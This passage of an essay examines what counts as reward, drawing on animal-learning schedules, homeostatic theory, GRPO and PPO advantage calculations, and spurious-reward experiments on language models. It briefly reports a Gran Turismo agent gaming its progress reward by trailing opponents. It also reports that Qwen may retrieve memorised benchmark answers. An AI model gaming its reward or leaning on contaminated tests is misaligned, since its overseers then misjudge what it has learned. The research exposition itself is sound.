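Timberlake and Wozny (1979), in *Reversibility of reinforcement between eating and running by schedule changes*, tested whether changing the schedule alone could reverse which of two activities rewards the other. They kept nine rats at 90 per cent of their normal weight and gave each a daily 20-minute session with food pellets and a running wheel. After measuring how much each rat ate and ran when both were free, they required it to do one activity to get access to the other, and set the amounts so that a rat doing its usual amount of the required activity would get only a third of its usual amount of the other. Six of the rats went through both versions, running to eat and eating to run.

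The rats ran more when running earned them food, as expected, but they also ate more when eating earned them time on the wheel. These rats were more likely to eat than to run, so by Premack's rule running should not have rewarded eating. The experimenters kept the rats equally hungry throughout, so a change in appetite doesn't explain the reversal, though it could have explained the one in Premack's experiment with thirst.

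The experiment has better controls than most in this literature. A rat that gets less time on the wheel might eat more simply because it has more time to eat. So in one control condition, each rat got as much running as it had under the schedule, but without having to eat first. In another, the running also came at the same points in the session as it had under the schedule. The rats ate more when they had to eat in order to run than in either control. The six rats that did both versions ate for an average of 726 seconds per session in order to run, compared with 653 seconds when they had food but no wheel. The increase was modest, but hungry rats were already eating for more than half of the 1,200-second session, which limited how much more they could eat. The rats also had no instructions, which removes the worry about the college students.

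Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan report that Konarski and colleagues found a similar reversal in classrooms. Grade-school children who coloured much more than they did arithmetic coloured even more when they had to colour to get arithmetic problems. In a later experiment with special-education students, arithmetic rewarded writing when the schedule made arithmetic scarce, and vice versa.

Killeen (2014), in *Pavlov + Skinner = Premack*, thinks Premack's rule can accommodate these results if "probability" means probability in the situation the schedule creates. Keeping an activity below its usual level makes the learner more likely to take it up when the chance comes. A rat that has hardly run all session may, at that moment, be more likely to run than to eat. Premack had similarly suggested in the 1970s working out, at each point in a session, how much of its usual running and eating a rat still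 had to do.

Timberlake and Wozny checked this version against their data. If it were right, eating should have increased most in the rats whose remaining running overtook their remaining eating early in the session. They found no such relation, though with so few rats they could easily have missed one. A stronger objection is that when a schedule requires the two activities in exactly their baseline proportion, the more likely activity stays more likely at every moment, yet Premack's own experiments had found that it doesn't reward the other. The revision also wouldn't save the trainer any work, because she would need the baseline and the terms of the schedule to calculate the new probabilities, and the response-deprivation condition requires only those.

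### Where the predictions go wrong

Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan advocate the disequilibrium theory, but they say that it sometimes predicts reinforcement where there is none and sometimes misses changes in behaviour that do occur. One reason is that the condition covers only two activities, while most learners have many. If a woman has to sew more to be allowed to read fiction, she may just read the non-fiction on her shelf instead of sewing more. A trainer who had measured only her sewing and fiction reading could not have predicted this.

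The condition also doesn't specify the period over which a learner notices a shortage. Rats don't seem to track shortages over intervals much longer than about 16 minutes, so a schedule that restricts their drinking over a whole day may satisfy the inequality and still have no effect. Some shortages also matter more than others. Rats may care less about losing some running than about losing some water.

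What rewards a learner can also depend on who is in control. In Kavanau's studies, deer mice worked to stop a wheel that was already turning and to start one that was locked. A record of how much a mouse runs wouldn't predict this, because it leaves out whether the mouse or somebody else started the wheel.

The shock experiments seem even harder for the theory to explain. A monkey free to choose would presumably take no shocks, so any schedule that delivers them imposes an excess, and lever pressing should fall. It did on some schedules, but on others the monkeys kept pressing session after session. A defender of the theory could reply that training had changed what these monkeys would freely do. That may be so, but someone would have to measure their free behavior after the training, because a baseline from an untrained monkey would have led to the wrong prediction.

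Measuring baselines is also slow. The trainer has to keep conditions constant until the learner's behaviour settles, and the result holds only for the circumstances in which she measured it. Many practitioners guess instead. Lattal (1969) required boys of 10 to 12 at a summer camp to brush their teeth before they could swim, and toothbrushing increased greatly. A trainer can tell without measuring that boys at camp would rather swim than brush their teeth. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan accept that a questionnaire or casual observation may be enough if the trainer only wants to know whether an activity will increase or decrease. She would need a measured baseline to predict the size of the change, or to find a less obvious reward such as arithmetic.

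### Reward as a fall in bodily need

None of this explains why a learner has the baseline it does. Premack said this of his own rule and considered it a strength. Under the rule, two equally likely activities should be equally rewarding, whether their likelihood is due to thirst, sugar or the temperature of the room. But a trainer who knew the cause might be able to use the learner's bodily condition to predict what will reward it, without measuring a baseline.

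Meehl had thought that physiologists knew too little for a definition of this kind. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, returned to the idea with a mathematical theory. They define primary rewards as outcomes that fulfil physiological needs. The body has a set point for each need, such as a preferred level of water, and the further its actual level is from the set point, the stronger the drive, D. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

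r = D(before) − D(after)

In a simple case, an animal has one need, with a set point of 10, and its drive D is the distance from that point. If its water level is 6, its drive is 4. A drink worth 3 units raises the level to 9 and lowers the drive to 1, so the reward is 4 − 1 = +3. If the level is already 9, the same drink raises it to 12, two units too high. The drive rises from 1 to 2, so the reward is 1 − 2 = −1. An observer who saw only the water could not tell whether it was a reward or a punishment.

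In this theory, the trainer controls only the drink, and the number that drives learning, r, comes from the learner's body. The learner then computes a prediction error from r and adjusts the value it gives to the action, as a diagram of Keramati and Gutkin's model shows. An animal that has always pressed a lever for water when its internal water level was 6 will expect +3. If it presses at level 9, it gets −1, so the prediction error is −4 and the value of pressing falls sharply.

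Defining reward as a difference also prevents an animal from accumulating reward by repeatedly making itself thirsty and then drinking, which it could do if drinking itself were rewarded. The animal loses 3 when its level drops from 9 to 6 and gains 3 when it drinks enough to return to 9, for a total of zero. More generally, the undiscounted sum of rewards depends only on the change in drive from start to finish. Keramati and Gutkin also prove, within their framework, that seeking rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

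The theory suits water and food better than pinball. Nobody has found a bodily level that a monkey restores by operating a hinged door. A rat's running is a less clear case, since Timberlake and Wozny mention that running and eating might both help to regulate body temperature. If one also assumed a set point for the child's play, with a drive that grows as she falls short of it, the evidence for that set point would be how much she plays when she is free to, which is her free-choice baseline again.

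### What the trainer can leave out

Both kinds of theory let the teacher with the toy train predict what will happen instead of waiting to see. She can watch what the child does in a free hour, set the terms so that his usual number of sums earns less than his usual time with the train, and predict that he will do more sums. She doesn't have to know what he thinks the train is for, or whether he takes it as praise, payment or a bribe. An experimenter who knows a rat's water level and set point can likewise predict whether water will reward it. Reward can therefore be specified in advance without knowing how the learner interprets the signal.

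A trainer can't specify what will reward a learner without measuring the learner's state. In the response-deprivation condition, the trainer chooses I and C, but Oi and Oc are the learner's baselines. Any values of I and C that make an activity rewarding for one child will fail for some other child with a different baseline. In the homeostatic formula, the trainer chooses the size of the drink, and the rest depends on the learner's body. The measurements also go out of date, sometimes within the hour. After the child has spent a rainy lunch break playing with the train, the baseline measured that morning may be useless.

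How a learner interprets a signal may still have an effect that these theories don't mention. How much arithmetic a child does in a free hour presumably depends partly on what she thinks of arithmetic. The prediction works only if her opinion stays roughly the same once arithmetic becomes something she has to do or has to earn. This is probably a safe assumption for rats, but less so for people. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan recommend getting a person's agreement to a schedule first, partly because people often go to great lengths to get around one, even if they imposed it on themselves. They also cite evidence that rewarding an activity can reduce how much people do it afterwards, when they are free to choose. A trainer can measure the new baseline once this has happened, but she could not have predicted the change from the old one.

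## Reward as a number in an update rule

The teacher with the toy train has to measure its effect on the child because she did not build him. An engineer builds the learner, or at least the part of it that learns. The engineer also writes the update rule, which fixes how each signal changes the learner's parameters (in a language model, its weights), and so can define a reward by reference to that rule, without measuring the signal's effect on the learner. Turing's 1950 definition rests on much the same idea.

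This argument from construction is right that people write the update rules of machines, unlike those of rats, and that anyone with the code can read them. But engineers often don't write the scores. In the training runs that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes, a second model scored a language model's answers to mathematical questions. In one version, the engineers kept retraining the second model using answers the first had recently produced, so the same answer could earn a different score in a later round. That doesn't weaken the argument much, because the engineer can still look up each score before the update uses it.

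An update rule determines the exact change to a model's parameters from the current parameters, the answers the model happened to produce, and the scores of all those answers. The claim that the rule fixes what each signal does is mistaken, because the effect of a score of 1 depends on the other inputs, just as the result of adding 1 depends on the starting number.

### Two sets of scores with the same effect

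*DeepSeekMath* introduced a method called group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which engineers have since used to train other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and the scorer gives each one a number. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

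advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose one trainer scores four answers 1, 0, 0 and 0, and another scores the same answers −1, −3, −3 and −3. The first trainer's scores have a mean of 0.25. Their squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the best answer and 0.0625 for each of the others, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The second trainer's scores have a mean of −2.5. Their squared distances are 2.25 for the best answer and 0.25 for each of the others, which average 0.75, so the standard deviation is 0.866.

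| Score | Score minus group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | 0.433 | +1.73 |
| 0 (three answers) | −0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58 |
| −1 | +1.5 | 0.866 | +1.73 |
| −3 (three answers) | −0.5 | 0.866 | −0.58 |

The two trainers change the model in exactly the same way, because the second trainer's scores are the first trainer's doubled, minus 3, and GRPO removes any such scaling or shift. Yet someone who saw only the scores would say that the first trainer gave a single reward and the second gave only punishments. To compute the standard deviation, the table follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) and divides the sum of the squared deviations by the number of answers. Dividing by one fewer, as statisticians often do, gives +1.5 and −0.5, again for both groups.

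So a score of −1 can make an answer more likely. But in a group that scored −1, 1, 1 and 1, the same score has an advantage of −1.73 and makes its answer less likely. If all four answers score 1, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the model. Engineers sometimes skip such groups. For example, the training run in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) updates the model only on answers whose advantage isn't zero.

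Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) remark in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's advantage keeps the sign of the raw reward. That is true of the scores they use, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, because the mean of a group containing both falls between the two scores. If the scores were −1 and −3 instead, a right answer would have a negative reward but a positive advantage.

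An engineer could instead define reward as a positive advantage rather than a positive score. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) does this, counting an answer as a positive sample if its advantage is above zero. This definition is better because the sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes the answer more or less likely. But the advantage depends on how good the model already is. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and half of the 64 are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1. If only one is right, its advantage is +7.94. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, which gives extra weight to questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong.

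The group mean in effect measures how well the model currently does on that question. It works somewhat like the child's free-choice baseline in the toy train schedule, but is more convenient because the algorithm measures it again at every update and the trainer never needs to see it.

### A reward of 5 that counts as a loss

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method from which GRPO was developed, takes its reward baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict how much reward is coming. If the critic predicts 8 and the model finishes its answer and receives a reward of 5, with no more reward to come, the prediction error is 5 − 8 = −3, and the update makes the answer less likely. If the critic had predicted 2, the same reward would have given an error of +3. A reward of −2 when the critic predicted −6 gives an error of +4.

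Subtracting a baseline can turn a reward into a punishment, but in the simplest algorithms of this family, a below-average reward acts like a punishment on average even without one. Say a model gives two answers equally often, one worth 5 and one worth 8. Without a baseline, each update makes the answer the model has just given more likely. But the update is larger for the answer worth 8, and the two probabilities have to add up to one, so the answer worth 5 becomes less likely over many updates. The average push on an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which for the answer worth 5 is 0.5 × (5 − 6.5) = −0.75. Subtracting the baseline gives the same average with much less noise.

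A negative prediction error is not quite a punisher in the psychologists' sense either. Some learners always choose the option with the highest estimated value. If that option's estimate falls from 8 to 7.7 and the next best is estimated at 4, the learner keeps choosing the same option just as often.

None of these calculations requires the learner to represent the score, let alone take it as praise or blame. The argument from construction therefore establishes that an engineer can specify what a reward signal will do to the parameters without considering how the learner interprets it. The engineer still has to account for the learner's state, because the learner's policy and expectations are inputs to the update rule.

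Knowing how an update changes the parameters is also not enough to know which behaviour will become more common. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes how engineers at Sony trained a program to race cars in the game Gran Turismo. They rewarded it for progress around the track and penalised it for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing traction. When an opponent was fast enough, the program learned to follow it and collect the progress reward without risking a collision. The engineers knew their update rule but had to watch the racing to find out what they had been rewarding. They then added a reward for overtaking.

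### Moving the zero point

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the update. In reinforcement learning more generally, adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is optimal only if the learner can affect how many rewards it gets.

If a robot works for exactly 100 steps a day and its designer adds 2 to the reward at every step, every policy earns 200 more per day, so the best policy is still the best. The same holds for a robot that never stops, if later rewards count for less by a factor γ at each step. Every policy then gains 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + …, which is 2/(1 − γ), or 20 if γ is 0.9.

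Suppose the robot can now leave the room through a door. It gets −1 for each step it spends in the room and nothing once it has left. With γ at 0.9, staying forever is worth −10 and leaving is worth 0, so the best policy is to leave at once. If the designer adds a constant 2 to the reward for each step in the room, staying forever is worth +10 and leaving is still worth 0, so the best policy reverses and the robot should never leave.

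Strictly speaking, though, the designer added 2 only to the rewards inside the room. Outside it, the robot in effect still receives 0 at every step. If those zeros had also risen to 2, leaving would have been worth 20 and staying only 10, so the robot would still have left. In practice, an episode ends when the agent leaves, and the agent receives no further reward. The sign of the reward then matters, because the agent gets zero by leaving.

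Designers use rewards and penalties per step to influence how long an episode lasts. A penalty of 1 per step encourages an agent to leave a maze quickly, whereas a reward of 1 per step would encourage it to stay. For a program that balances a pole on a cart, the natural choice is a reward of 1 per step. With a penalty instead, and an episode that ended when the pole fell, the best policy would be to drop the pole. A language model also affects the length of its episode, because it decides when to end its answer. A single score for the whole answer causes no difficulty, but a bonus of 1 per token would favour rambling, and a penalty of 1 per token would favour stopping early.

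Nobody can tell from the sign of the number whether training is pleasant or unpleasant for a machine, supposing it could be either. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes a pole-balancing program that scored 0 when the pole was nearly straight, −1 when it tilted and −1000 when it fell. The program never received a positive number, and a story about an animal treated this way would be horrible. But an agent whose lifespan is fixed behaves identically if the designer adds 1000 to every score, so that a straight pole earns 1000, a tilt 999 and a fall 0. If the program experiences anything, the experience seems unlikely to depend on which set of scores the designer uses. The essay treats happiness as a whole collection of responses to things that are good for an organism, and cites evidence that learning and liking are separate processes in the brain. Changing dopamine levels alters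 how much animals and people want a reward but often leaves their signs of enjoying it unchanged.

### Whether reward belongs to the environment or the agent

In the argument from construction, reward comes from outside the agent, as it does in the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, where the environment passes rewards to the agent. Mathewson quotes their question of how to design the part of the environment "responsible for computing each scalar reward and sending it to the agent". Haas allows that the environment can include parts of a robot's own body, such as its battery gauge and the circuit that converts the gauge's reading into a reward. This makes it less odd to say that a low battery punishes the robot from outside.

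Barto also wrote a 2009 paper with Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis about where rewards come from and whether they should count as internal or external to the agent. Mathewson draws an alternative view from this and related work, in which the environment only changes state, with or without the agent's help, and the agent computes the reward internally. The agent still can't change its reward function during its lifetime. Evolution, or an engineer's imitation of it, shapes that function from outside by trying many agents. Keramati and Gutkin's thirsty animal fits this view well, since the world supplies only water and the body computes the reward.

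According to Mathewson, if the reward is part of the environment, researchers can compare several agents fairly against a single standard. If each agent has its own reward, they lose that comparison, but environment designers no longer have to design a reward too, and the signal may be easier for the agent to interpret. Mathewson thinks rewards come from humans. Even in the simplest pole-balancing exercise, somebody decided what counted as good and wrote it into the code.

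In *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, the blogger tarun360 agrees with Yoav Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii, who both object to modelling reward as part of the environment. A common fix is to add internal rewards for surprise or prediction error, but tarun360 argues that this fails to explain human curiosity.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) make the broader complaint, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, that researchers have an agreed mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. The environment model is the Markov decision process, in which the present state contains all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. A particular learning algorithm can't serve as the model of an agent, because it is only one example of the logic an agent might follow. Abel and colleagues don't move the reward inside the agent, but their complaint bears on the argument from construction.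 That argument requires a clear line between the signal and its receiver, and they list the agent–environment boundary among the questions that are hard to study without a general model of an agent. Hadi (2026) reports in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* that when Abel presented the paper to a journal club, the discussion covered the origins of reward, and Ho stressed the paper's anti-behaviourist implications.

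Part of this dispute is about labels, since moving the boundary changes no calculation. In GRPO, the score still comes from outside the model, and the advantage still comes from comparing that score with the scores of the model's other answers. But the choice of boundary does affect how people describe differences between learners. Suppose a thirsty animal and a sated one get the same drink after the same action, and only the thirsty one repeats it. If the drink is the reward, the animals received the same reward and learned different things. If the reward is the fall in drive, they received different rewards and may have learned from them in the same way. A trainer has reason to prefer the first description because she can deliver a drink.

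### Keeping reward and punishment apart

Everything so far has assumed that reward and punishment lie on one scale. Abel and colleagues question whether one scale can express every goal. They build on a proof by Bowling and others that a reward function can represent a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires a preference or indifference between any two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. They also cite proofs that a single number cannot capture some goals with several criteria, and that rewards made up of several numbers can express strictly more.

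Sands, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Valence-partitioned learning signals drive choice behavior and phenomenal subjective experience in humans* (2023) that people learn about rewards and punishments separately. In the standard theory, a punishment is a negative reward, so an equal gain and loss cancel out. A plant that provides a good meal (+4) and bad cramps (−4) leaves the learner with the same estimate as a plant that does nothing. In their alternative, one system learns to predict good outcomes and another learns to predict bad ones, each from its own prediction errors. The learner therefore remembers both the meal and the cramps, and can give the meal more weight when it is starving.

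They tested this on 47 people, who made choices that could win or lose them money while in a brain scanner. The two-part model fit the choices better than the standard one. Its separate estimates and prediction errors for rewards and punishments also helped predict how people said they felt about the outcomes. This was a preprint with a fairly small sample, and losing money in an experiment is a mild punishment, so the study doesn't settle how brains handle pain.

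If they are right, a learner with separate systems for reward and punishment has a built-in zero point. Suppose an experimenter adds enough money to every outcome to turn all the losses into small gains. A standard learner would keep the same preferences. A two-part learner would process every outcome through its reward system, leaving its punishment system with nothing to learn from, and it might choose differently. Whether a negative number is a punishment therefore depends on which update rule uses it.

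Engineers have also tried separating reward from punishment in language models. Zhu and colleagues trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each, and compared updating only on the right answers, only on the wrong ones, or on both. Before training, one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 63.2 per cent of a set of test problems at the first attempt. Rewarding right answers raised this to 74.1 per cent, penalising wrong answers raised it to 75.7, and GRPO, which does both, raised it to 76.3. When success meant solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, the untrained model and the one trained on penalties alone both solved 96.9 per cent, while the one trained on rewards alone, whose answers had become less varied, solved 91.2.

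It is surprising that the two differ at all, because a model's chances of being right and wrong add up to one. Raising the first is therefore the same objective as lowering the second, and Zhu and colleagues' two formulas differ only by a constant. This is again a difference in the zero point, since one scheme scores right and wrong answers 1 and 0 and the other scores them 0 and −1. *NFT* (2025) uses a similar identity to train a model on its wrong answers. A model's overall behaviour is a mixture of its behaviour when right and its behaviour when wrong, weighted by how often each happens, so a better estimate of the wrong part also gives information about the right part.

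The difference presumably arises because real training samples only a few answers at a time. Rewarding a right answer makes it more probable and all other answers less probable, including right ones the model didn't give. The model then gives the rewarded answer more often and is rewarded for it again. A penalty makes the answer the model gave less probable and spreads the lost probability among the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities.

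Suppose that at some point in an answer the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It picks the most likely one, and the answer turns out to be wrong. In the formula that Zhu and colleagues derive, the push on the chosen token is −0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.24, while the other two get +0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18 and +0.6 × 0.1 = +0.06. The second choice gets the larger increase, so a penalty works well if that choice is a good one. If the model had given the wrong token a probability of 0.99, the push would have been only about −0.01. Zhu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the tokens a model is very confident about are often ordinary grammar that happens to occur in a wrong answer. But it also means that a penalty does little to correct a mistake the model is very confident about.

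Keeping both kinds of update but cutting the weight of the rewards to a tenth gave the best results overall. That model matched the best first-attempt accuracy, 76.6 per cent, and solved 96.7 per cent of problems within 256 attempts. For language models, then, the main reason to separate reward from punishment is to adjust their weights independently. Engineers still disagree about which matters more. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* cites some who would discard the penalised samples altogether, and others who find that making bad answers less likely helps a model settle on good ones faster.

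Some of the disagreement may come from using different learners. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training on penalties alone works when the model is already strong in the subject. When the model is weak, as with some logic puzzles, it brings no noticeable improvement, and training on right answers alone does consistently better. The formula would lead one to expect this, since taking probability away from one bad answer doesn't help much if the model's alternatives are also bad. The choice of wrong answers also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) finds that adding wrong answers indiscriminately often leaves a model worse than ordinary reinforcement learning does, while adding wrong answers with coherent, plausible reasoning improves it. To produce such answers, the experimenters trained a separate model with a reward that went up when its final answer was wrong.

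A penalty can even teach the model the thing it penalises. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) showed a small language model a set of passwords only in examples that trained it not to produce them. In one set-up, the model afterwards guessed those passwords 13 per cent more often than it would have by chance, even though the minus sign in the update rule was in the right place.

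## The same rewards given to different learners

Even an engineer who can read the update rule can't tell what a learner will learn from a score without knowing the learner's state. To find out how much the state matters, a researcher can give the same reward signals to several learners and compare what they learn. This is hard with children, who differ in what rewards them and probably in how they learn. Researchers have come closer to this comparison with patients whose medication alters their brain chemistry, and closer still with language models, because they can copy a model exactly and apply the same update rule to every model they train.

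### Parkinson's patients on and off medication

Parkinson's disease destroys many of the cells that supply the brain with dopamine, and patients usually take drugs such as L-dopa to compensate. Since dopamine neurons seem to signal prediction errors, the drugs might change how patients learn from good and bad outcomes. *By Carrot or by Stick* (Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly, 2004) tested this with 30 patients and 19 healthy people of similar age.

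Each participant saw two Japanese characters, picked one, and then read either "Correct!" or "Incorrect". The characters came in three pairs, and the feedback was partly random. In the easiest pair, character A was correct 80 per cent of the time and character B 20 per cent. Someone who learns to pick A over B may have learned that A is good, that B is bad, or both. To separate these, the experimenters then paired A and B with the other characters and gave no more feedback. Choosing A in these new pairs suggests learning from "Correct!", and avoiding B suggests learning from "Incorrect".

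Frank and colleagues reasoned that an unexpectedly good outcome produces a burst of dopamine and a bad one a dip. Unmedicated patients have too little dopamine for a strong burst, whereas medication may keep the level too high for the dip to register. So medicated patients should learn better from success, and unmedicated patients from failure.

The results went in that direction. Medication changed the balance between choosing A and avoiding B (p = 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05), although the groups had taken about equally long to learn the original pairs. But only nine medicated patients, nine unmedicated patients and 11 healthy participants remained after the experimenters excluded people who failed even the easiest pair. The difference in choosing A was not significant by itself (p = 0.14), and neither was the difference in avoiding B (p = 0.07). A second task, with 17 medicated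 and eight unmedicated patients, gave the same overall pattern.

Later studies have given mixed results. *A network model of basal ganglia for understanding the roles of dopamine* describes an experiment by Bódi and colleagues in which patients won or lost 25 points at a time. Patients who had never taken medication were more sensitive to punishment, and recently medicated patients did better with reward. Grogan, Tsivos and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson’s disease*, list more than a dozen other studies that found at least part of the pattern, but they did not find it in their own three experiments.

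Grogan and colleagues tested 18 patients in each experiment, both on and off medication. The first two experiments used a simpler task with smiling and frowning faces. The patients learned it well, and medication made no significant difference to choosing A or avoiding B. The third experiment repeated the original 2004 task, but its results are hard to interpret because the patients barely learned it. In 2004, medicated patients had chosen A 78 per cent of the time and unmedicated patients had avoided B 82 per cent of the time. In the repeat, the figures were 53 and 51 per cent, close to guessing. The meta-analysis *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson’s disease and its relationship with dopamine state* pooled four studies that had compared the same patients on and off medication, across reinforcement learning tasks in general. It found no significant difference, though four studies were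 probably too few to detect a modest one.

It is also unclear whether the medication affects learning at all. In the 2004 study, patients were either on medication for both training and testing or off it for both. Grogan and colleagues describe a later study in which some patients trained without medication and took it before the test. Medication at the test made them favour the characters that had brought success, while medication during training had no effect. In another study, each choice produced one of two shapes, and participants learned only after training that one shape meant winning money and the other meant losing it. Patients on medication at the test still did better with the best option and worse with the worst one, although training had involved no rewards or punishments. If medication works mainly at the moment of choice, the patients may have learned the same things from the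 same signals and then acted on them differently.

Even if the original result is right, the experiment doesn't hold the update rule fixed. If dopamine carries the prediction error, a drug that changes dopamine levels may alter the update rule, or something very like it.

### Coin flips as rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave several language models the same rewards under the same update rule, GRPO, in which an answer's advantage depends on how its score compares with the other scores in its group. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Before this training, it solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. They then trained copies of it with rewards that had less and less to do with the right answer.

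| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The strangest result is that the model improved even when a coin flip decided which answers were rewarded. Rewarding mostly right answers doesn't explain the improvement, because GRPO makes some answers in a group more likely and others less likely. If most of the rewarded answers were right, most of the penalised ones were too. The coin didn't have to be fair, since rewarding 70, 30 or even 0.1 per cent of answers at random eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, while rewarding none of them changed nothing.

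Llama and OLMo models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from the coin flips or got worse. The OLMo models did improve when the rewards were correct, so the training procedure was working. Shao and colleagues looked for something Qwen2.5-Math did before training that the others did not. They found that 65 per cent of its answers contained Python code. It had no way to run the code, so it wrote out what it predicted the code would print. The answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. After training on coin flips, more than 90 per cent of its answers contained code.

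If every answer had switched to code and the success rate of code had stayed the same, accuracy would have risen from 49.4 to about 61 per cent, roughly half of the actual gain. This estimate is rough because the problems that the model first tackled in words may have been harder or easier than the others. But it is consistent with the experimenters' finding that, averaged over the rewards they studied, 58.3 per cent of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched from words to code.

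They also induced the habit directly by making each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose by 15 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell by 21.6 points for one of the Llama models. A version of OLMo already wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, but it did worse with code than without. So a reward that strengthens code-writing will help one model and harm another, even though both learn to write more code.

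Other faulty rewards also affect some models more than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on some of the questions. With 40 per cent reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 per cent on MATH-500, compared with about 76 per cent with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed.

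### Where the improvement comes from

The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. In the 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which is part of GRPO. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the model from changing too much based on old data, clipping stops the updates from raising or lowering a token's probability further once that probability has changed by a set fraction since the model wrote the batch.

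Suppose clipping limits the change in a token's probability to 20 per cent of its starting value. If the token starts at 0.9, rewards can raise its probability freely, because the upper limit would be 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1, but penalties can't lower it below 0.72. If the token starts at 0.1, the limits are 0.12 and 0.08, and the model can reach both. Clipping therefore restrains penalties on very likely tokens more than it restrains rewards. Over many random rewards, the model increasingly does what it already tended to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math included writing useful code.

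When the experimenters removed clipping in three different ways, the model did not show the same rise in accuracy or use of code over 650 steps. But further runs without clipping were erratic, and some improved by chance. Clipping may make the gains reliable without being necessary for them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping does not explain the gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* explains the effect of random rewards by the strength of the model. Random rewards do damage when they favour a wrong answer over a right one, and a model that is usually right gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. This fits the finding that smaller models benefit less from random rewards. By itself, though, the explanation seems to account better for why random rewards do little harm to a strong model than for why they help it.

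Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test. In figures cited by Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500, and a comparison model 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, give this some support. On the 2024 problems, coin flips raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the cutoff for the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which correct rewards improved performance on newly generated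 arithmetic problems but random rewards did not.

Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-Math stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems. Mao and colleagues also found that random rewards produced some large gains in an OLMo model on problems they had generated themselves.

Some of the original 21.4-point gain may be ability that a different prompt would have brought out without training. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to its prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its starting score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in Shao's paper and similar ones with official or standardised figures, to check whether the untrained models' reported scores were too low.

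These explanations are compatible, and researchers have not settled how much each contributes. Under all of them, the effect of the coin-flip rewards depends on the learner's state, so settling the question is less important for defining reward. Clipping is part of the update rule, but it can only amplify habits the model already has. The other explanations depend on what the model has memorised, how often it is right, or what it can do with a better prompt.

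### Two checkpoints trained on identical answers

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, each model wrote its own answers during training, so the coin-flip rewards went to different answers for each model. The comparison therefore held the reward procedure fixed but not the rewarded behaviour. Mao and colleagues removed this difference in rewarded behaviour.

Mao and colleagues used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, copies of the model saved at different points in training. The earlier one came from the end of general training on text, after 3,896 billion tokens. The later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens, about 0.13 per cent more, from a selected mixture with more task-focused material. Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic word problems, and a coin flip decided whether each answer got a reward. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, keeping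 each answer's reward the same for both. They did this 16 times, with new answers and new coin flips each time, and tested every trained model on 200 other problems.

| Who wrote the answers | Learner | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
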